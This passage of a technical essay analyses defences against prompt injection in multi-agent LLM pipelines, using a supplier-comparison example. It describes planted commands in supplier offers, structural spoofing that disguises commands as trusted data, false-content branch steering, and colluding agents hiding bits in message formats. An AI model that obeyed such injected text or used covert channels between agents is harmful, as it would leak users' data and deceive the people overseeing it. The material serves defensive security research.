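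The buyer's company can safely label everything from a supplier's agent as untrusted without the supplier's help. Protecting data sent to the supplier is harder. Once a supplier's agent has the buyer's budget, the buyer's label restricts how the agent uses that figure only if the supplier's software enforces the label. Reid and colleagues describe this as a general limit, since a company can't unilaterally control agents that another organisation governs.

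### False advice in an email that may be sent

None of these labels stops the false recall claim from reaching the manager. In the sealed-variable version of the pipeline, the variable "advice" is labeled untrusted, but the plan and the manager's address come from the user, so the email goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed plans leave the body of an email open to manipulation. Costa and colleagues note that a quarantined model could obey an instruction to return an empty summary.

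An instruction hidden in an offer can exploit the same gap. If supplier C's offer tells the quarantined model to recommend C regardless of price, the model may obey and write a persuasive case for C. The email would still go to the right person at the right time. The guarantee covers which actions the pipeline takes, so it blocks hidden commands to act but not commands to write something false.

A stricter policy could also require the body of the email to be trusted, but then the pipeline could never send a recommendation based on the offers. Prompt Flow Integrity would instead ask the user to approve the text. Since every recommendation depends on the offers, it would ask every time, and the user would still have to check the recall claim herself.

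False content can also affect which actions in a plan are carried out. If the program excludes any supplier that has recalled a product, the false claim of a recall removes supplier B. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the plan already contained both branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examined the problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Even when different models checked what was on the screen, they had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones without disrupting normal work.

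A fixed plan can even make honest mistakes harder to catch. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator had written its program before the answer arrived, so the program continued without accounting for the substitution. An orchestrator that read the reply might have noticed the mismatch.

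### Limited harm against lost flexibility

Defenders of these systems reply that limiting harm is achievable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful, narrower agents can. A manager can question a wrong recommendation before signing a contract, but nobody can take back prices that have already reached a competitor.

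Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers measure the performance an agent loses when it is protected. Existing studies compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its important actions. In their own test on AgentDojo, which allowed no approvals, an ordinary agent on OpenAI's o3-mini could complete 24% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and their new system, Prudentia, 59%. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily.

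When Prudentia does need a person's input, it can ask her to vouch for a document once instead of asking her to approve each action that follows. A to-do list with ten items then requires one question instead of ten. But if she overlooks an eleventh item that an attacker planted, the system will treat it as trusted.

The main objection is that agents are useful because they can change course. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right actions depend on what the agent discovers along the way in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and 43% to 44% of banking and Slack tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of their systems' task failures to plans that were fixed too early. CaMeL's planning model also needs the format of a tool's output in advance, but suppliers' offers come in many formats.

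*AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that change more as they unfold. Every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than the undefended model did, although not all of those defences used a fixed plan. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because it consults its planning model at every step, but this can use many more tokens. In the tests on computer-operating agents, FIDES added 29.6 times the tokens an undefended agent used, while CaMeL added 1.9 times.

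A fixed plan suits some jobs better than others. A company that compares three offers every month can write the plan once, with a branch for a missing price and another for a late offer. An agent investigating why a supplier keeps missing deliveries can't list its steps in advance, because each answer determines the next question. A fixed plan would have defeated Triedman and colleagues' fake permission error, but it would also have failed on a real one that the plan didn't cover.

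## Do structured message formats close the channel?

A fixed plan can't react to surprises because the planning model never reads what the other agents found. Structured messages might let it read some of their findings safely. A structured message has a fixed set of named fields, each with a declared type such as a number or a date, and ordinary code rejects anything that doesn't match. If supplier C's offer reached the orchestrator only as a price and a number of days, no field could carry the planted command. But a structured message can still have a field that accepts any text.

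### Typed parts that accept any text

In the A2A protocol, a message between agents consists of typed parts. According to Google Cloud's reference page *Part*, each part contains exactly one of four kinds of content: plain text, raw file data, a web address, or a block of data in JSON, a common notation for named fields and their values. Software can reject a part that breaks this rule, but it can't use the rule to reject a command, because text parts and the values in a JSON block may contain any string.

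*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), gives a sample message whose only part is a plain-language request for a driving route that avoids tolls. A request to email three suppliers' prices to a stranger would be equally valid under the format. A2A agents also publish a "card", a structured description of what they do and where to reach them. The card goes into the input of any model that considers using the agent, and Ghumare warns that the card's descriptions and sample prompts can contain planted instructions.

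Types help with status reports. The state of an A2A task comes from a fixed list that includes "working", "completed" and "rejected". Software can read that state directly instead of searching a sentence for the word "approve", as Microsoft's sample code did. But an agent can still report a false state, and the explanation it attaches is free text.

### Commands disguised as data

An attacker can also make free text look structured. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026), a survey of prompt injection, sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text. One of its six classes is structural spoofing, which imitates the format of a trusted source. This class includes structured-data disguise, which uses tags or data fields to present the attacker's text as trusted data or as a notice to the model. In an example from AgentDojo, the attacker puts a command inside a tag named "information"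 and signs it with the user's name.

Structural spoofing is common in existing tests. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the most frequent pairing, found in 1,633 of them, was structural spoofing with a manipulated instruction. They also summarize several AI companies' documents, which give messages from subagents no authority to issue instructions. Spoofing can get around this rule by making a message look as if it came from a source with more authority.

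Supplier C could end its offer with text that looks like a record from the buyer's own system, with a "verified" field set to true and a "next step" field containing the command. If the reader copies this text into the summary field of its report, ordinary code still treats everything between that field's quotation marks as one string, even if it looks like further fields. But the analyst's model processes the same characters as part of one long input, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh the tag around it.

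A strict check can also fail if the checker and the receiver parse the same message differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, prevent this by parsing each message once and passing on only the parsed result.

### Allowing only numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* keeps Willison's split between a quarantined agent and a privileged one, but removes free text from what the quarantined agent can pass on. The privileged agent may read the quarantined agent's findings only if every value is an integer, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance.

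None of these values can carry a new command, because the developer has already fixed what each one means. An attacker who controls the quarantined agent can change a delivery time from 14 days to 40, but can't make the number 40 mean "email the prices to this address". A choice from a list may even be an instruction, such as "ask for a new quotation", but the developer wrote and checked it.

A long list of numbers would weaken this protection because it could encode text, with 1 for A, 2 for B and so on, which the privileged model might decode. The researchers therefore keep lists short. It would make sense to limit the size of each number too, since a 40-digit integer can encode 20 letters at two digits each, and the paper's general definition of an integer sets no maximum. A model would be unlikely to decode such a number unprompted, but a limit has almost no downside.

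The researchers built three agents that have to base decisions on outside text, so sealed variables alone wouldn't work.

- The shopping agent buys a product that matches the user's request. The attacker adds text to one review of the right product, warning that the product is illegal and ordering the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined agent turns each review into two scores.
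- The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The attacker replies with a request for the user's whole calendar. In the protected version, only a list of proposed time slots reaches the privileged agent.
- The bug-fixing agent repairs software after reading a bug report. The attacker adds an order to create an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined agent passes on the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given by file number and line numbers. A planner that hasn't seen the report then drafts three repair plans, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best one.

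| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable loss in performance. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, which the researchers attribute to how people write real bug reports. People explain in words what went wrong and what they expected instead, which a line number can't convey. The researchers also had to test extensively to find a set of fields that worked for this agent.

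Each case study used a single attack text, so the attack success rates without protection are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The zero rates with protection are more reliable because they follow from the design, and the researchers measured them only as a check. But these zeros cover only attacks that give an agent commands. The researchers exclude attacks that mislead an agent with false input, because they consider the agent to be still doing its assigned task. They also acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined agent to pass on irrelevant values that mislead the privileged one.

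### What an attacker can do with two scores

For each review, the shopping agent's quarantined half returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Each score has 11 possible values, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible messages. A choice among 121 equally likely messages carries log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, so the two scores together can carry about a letter and a half.

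That is far too little to spell out a command, but it can change which product the agent buys. An attacker who wants to damage a product needs a review that scores 0 for support and 10 for relevance. He doesn't have to inject anything to get one, because a quarantined agent working exactly as intended would give those scores to a convincing fake review.

The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, which limits the effect of any one review. Suppose five honest reviews give support scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3, for a median of 8. Adding one hostile review with a score of 0 lowers the median only to 7.5, but adding four lowers it to 3. If the attacker wrote the product's only review, he sets both medians.

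In the experiment, the attacker controlled one review of the right product and tried to stop the agent from buying it. The median may therefore have contributed to the protected agent's result of zero, along with the restriction to numbers. The researchers didn't test an attacker with several fake reviews.

### The three offers as typed fields

A developer could apply the same format to the supplier comparison. The reader would return one record for each offer, perhaps with these fields.

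| Field | Accepted values | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in whole euros | 1 to 100,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Delivery time in days | 1 to 365 | 365 | 8.5 |
| Warranty | None, one year, two years, longer | 4 | 2 |
| Recall reported for A, B and C | Yes or no for each | 8 | 3 |

Supplier C's command to email out the other suppliers' prices doesn't fit in any of these fields. The analyst could then answer with one of the three suppliers and one of four fixed reasons, which makes 12 possible messages, or about 3.6 bits. Ordinary code would insert the answer into an email template and send the email to the manager.

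Unlike a fixed plan, typed fields also limit what a manipulated agent can write in the email. The manager would receive at most supplier C's name and a stock reason, rather than a persuasive case for C. A manipulated analyst could still choose C.

The false claim that supplier B has recalled its product fits the format as a "yes" in one field. That field takes up one bit of about 30 in the record, but it could make supplier B lose the contract. The record also omits the words "according to supplier C" unless the developer adds a field for the source. Ordinary code can fill in that field based on whose offer the reader opened, and no agent can lose it while summarising. The record would then show the analyst that a competitor had reported the recall, but not whether the recall had happened.

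Removing the recall fields would stop the false claim, but it would have the same drawbacks as a filter that lets an offer describe only the supplier's own goods.

Fixed fields also leave out anything the developer didn't foresee. If supplier C's price excludes customs duty, the reader has no field to record that in, and the analyst compares the wrong totals. A field for "other conditions" would solve this, but it would have to accept free text, which would reopen the channel. A safer option is a yes-or-no field that marks offers containing something the format can't express, so that a person reads the original. Supplier C could trigger that field as often as it liked, but this would interrupt the person without leaking a price list.

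### Counting the choices that remain

The calculation for the two scores works for any format. If an agent has M acceptable messages to choose from, its choice can carry at most log₂ M bits. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows that colluding agents can use this entire capacity if they are free to choose and have agreed in advance what each choice means. Checking the format doesn't prevent this, because every message they send is valid.

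The bits also add up over a conversation. Twenty messages of 6.9 bits each carry 138 bits in total, enough for a password of 29 letters. Only agents that share a code can exploit this, so it matters when an attacker has compromised both the sender and the receiver. Supplier C shares no code with the buyer's analyst, so it can convey only what the fields already mean.

A sender can vary some parts of a message without changing its content. Three named fields can appear in six different orders, which lets a colluding sender hide another 2.6 bits, and synonyms for the same tool let it hide more. Tailor's protocol removes these options by converting every message to one standard form before accepting it. The sender can still choose between answers that differ in content, such as two plans that would both do the job. The protocol can reduce that choice only by setting a rule for which acceptable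 answer the sender must give.

Tailor measured how much stricter formats help by training a decoder to recover a hidden signal from the agents' messages. With unrestricted messages, the decoder was 31.5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common signal. When messages only had to fit a fixed schema, it was no more accurate than that guess. The agents ran on small open models, and Tailor cautions that a stronger decoder might recover something this one missed.

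The full protocol also requires a cryptographic proof that each message follows the rules, which brings the median time per turn to 27.5 seconds. At that rate, a 15-message workflow would take nearly seven minutes. If the system requires a proof only every sixth turn, the other turns take less than a millisecond each. For the supplier pipeline, a schema check and a standard form would probably be enough, because the proof guards against colluding agents and can't show whether supplier B recalled anything.

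### Comparisons of free text and structured messages

The type-directed agents use a different message format from the unprotected agents, but they also divide the work between two agents. Measuring the effect of the format alone would require comparing free-text and structured messages in the same pipeline.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, come closest to answering this. They tested 22,899 attack emails from a Microsoft competition on a single GPT-5 mini agent that could read and send email, and 649 succeeded. They then reran those 649 with JSON summaries, with a separate reader that couldn't send email, and with both.

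| Set-up | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 (100%) | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate reader and sender | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

Most of the drop in successful attacks evidently came from separating the agents. Once they were separate, using JSON changed the number of successful attacks by only two, which could easily be chance. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 649 attempts that is 0.46%, which is higher than the 0.31% without JSON.

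Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had already succeeded once, which is why the reduction for the single agent starts at 100% and, at 14.2% afterward, looks more impressive. Models respond with some randomness, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second run without any change. The same selection makes the separate reader look somewhat more effective than it is.

Their JSON format also had free-text fields for an email summary and a list of action items. Text from the attack got into 63.7% of the summaries in the full system. Cheng and Tsao argue that the commands arrived without the persuasive context that had made them effective. That may be true of these emails, which were written to fool a single agent, but an attacker who knew about the summary could word a command so that it still worked after being summarized. The researchers didn't test such attacks.

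*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also changed the format and the architecture together. The main agent hands each tool call to a worker with a separate input, and the worker may return only JSON that fits a declared schema. On AgentDojo, this arrangement let through 2.19% of attacks, or 0.78% with an added validator and sanitiser. The system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than an unprotected agent did.

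Another of their measurements suggests that separation explains much of this result. In tasks with four tool calls, planted text succeeded against the unprotected agent 60.5% of the time when it arrived with the first call, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. Text that arrives early stays in the agent's input for every later decision. A separate worker keeps the original text out of the main agent's input, whatever format the worker answers in.

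### Conversations with an outside agent

A developer can also impose a format on a conversation with an outside agent, such as a supplier's sales agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a user's assistant that deals with a travel, insurance or property agent. The outside agent may try to obtain private information, or get the assistant to ignore the user's wishes or misuse its tools.

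Their defence converts each incoming message in three steps. First, a language model extracts the content into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night and star rating. Ordinary code then deletes every field or value that the format doesn't permit. Finally, names that can't be listed in advance, such as those of hotels, are replaced with identifiers like "hotel_3", so the receiving agent never sees a command written as a hotel's name. A model derived the permitted fields beforehand from honest conversations.

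For travel planning with GPT-5, conversion alone reduced the success rate of attacks on the assistant's behaviour from 55.3% to 1.1%. Ratings of the finished plans rose from 7.7 to 8.3 out of 10, and the plans continued to cover around 95% of the required items. Attempts to extract private information still succeeded 20.7% of the time, down from 88.5%. A second filter, which makes the user's data less specific before the assistant receives it, lowered that rate to 7.8%.

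Conversion also removes some misleading content. In one example, a property agent used urgency and speculative returns to promote a home that was $35,000 over budget. The assistant received only the property type, price and number of bedrooms, saw that the price was too high, and asked for alternatives. A format like this would also have had no field for the arguments of the trained persuader that Ju and colleagues placed in a debate.

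However, converting a message to a structured format doesn't filter out false information, such as a false price. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude invented facts from their threat model and note that conversion may even make them more convincing, because a clean record gives the assistant fewer reasons for suspicion. They write that the code catches any manipulation of the converting model, but it can catch only values that break the format, so a manipulated converter could still enter a wrong price within the permitted range.

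In about three-quarters of the remaining cases where the assistant acted against the user's wishes, the outside agent had made a valid offer, usually for insurance or an extra that the user didn't need. The format removed the sales talk but couldn't filter out offers the user didn't want. In the other cases, the assistant made mistakes without any influence from the outside agent.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared free text with structured messages in the same conversations and found a large effect. But besides changing the notation, converting free text to structured messages discards persuasive language, limits the facts that can pass and replaces names. A converter that wrote the same permitted facts as ordinary sentences might have protected the assistant just as well.

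So none of these studies isolates the effect of the format. An experiment that did would keep the models, tools, tasks and division of labour the same, and change only the message from the reader to the orchestrator. The reader would write free prose in one version and put the same prose into JSON fields in another. A third version would allow only typed values. In a fourth, ordinary code would turn those typed values into plain sentences before the orchestrator read them. If the last two versions performed equally well, the protection would come from limiting the content, not from the notation.

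The attackers would have to know which version they faced, adapt to it, and try false claims as well as commands. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Some of the offers should contain an important condition that no field covers, such as customs duty, because otherwise the experiment would understate the typed format's drawbacks.
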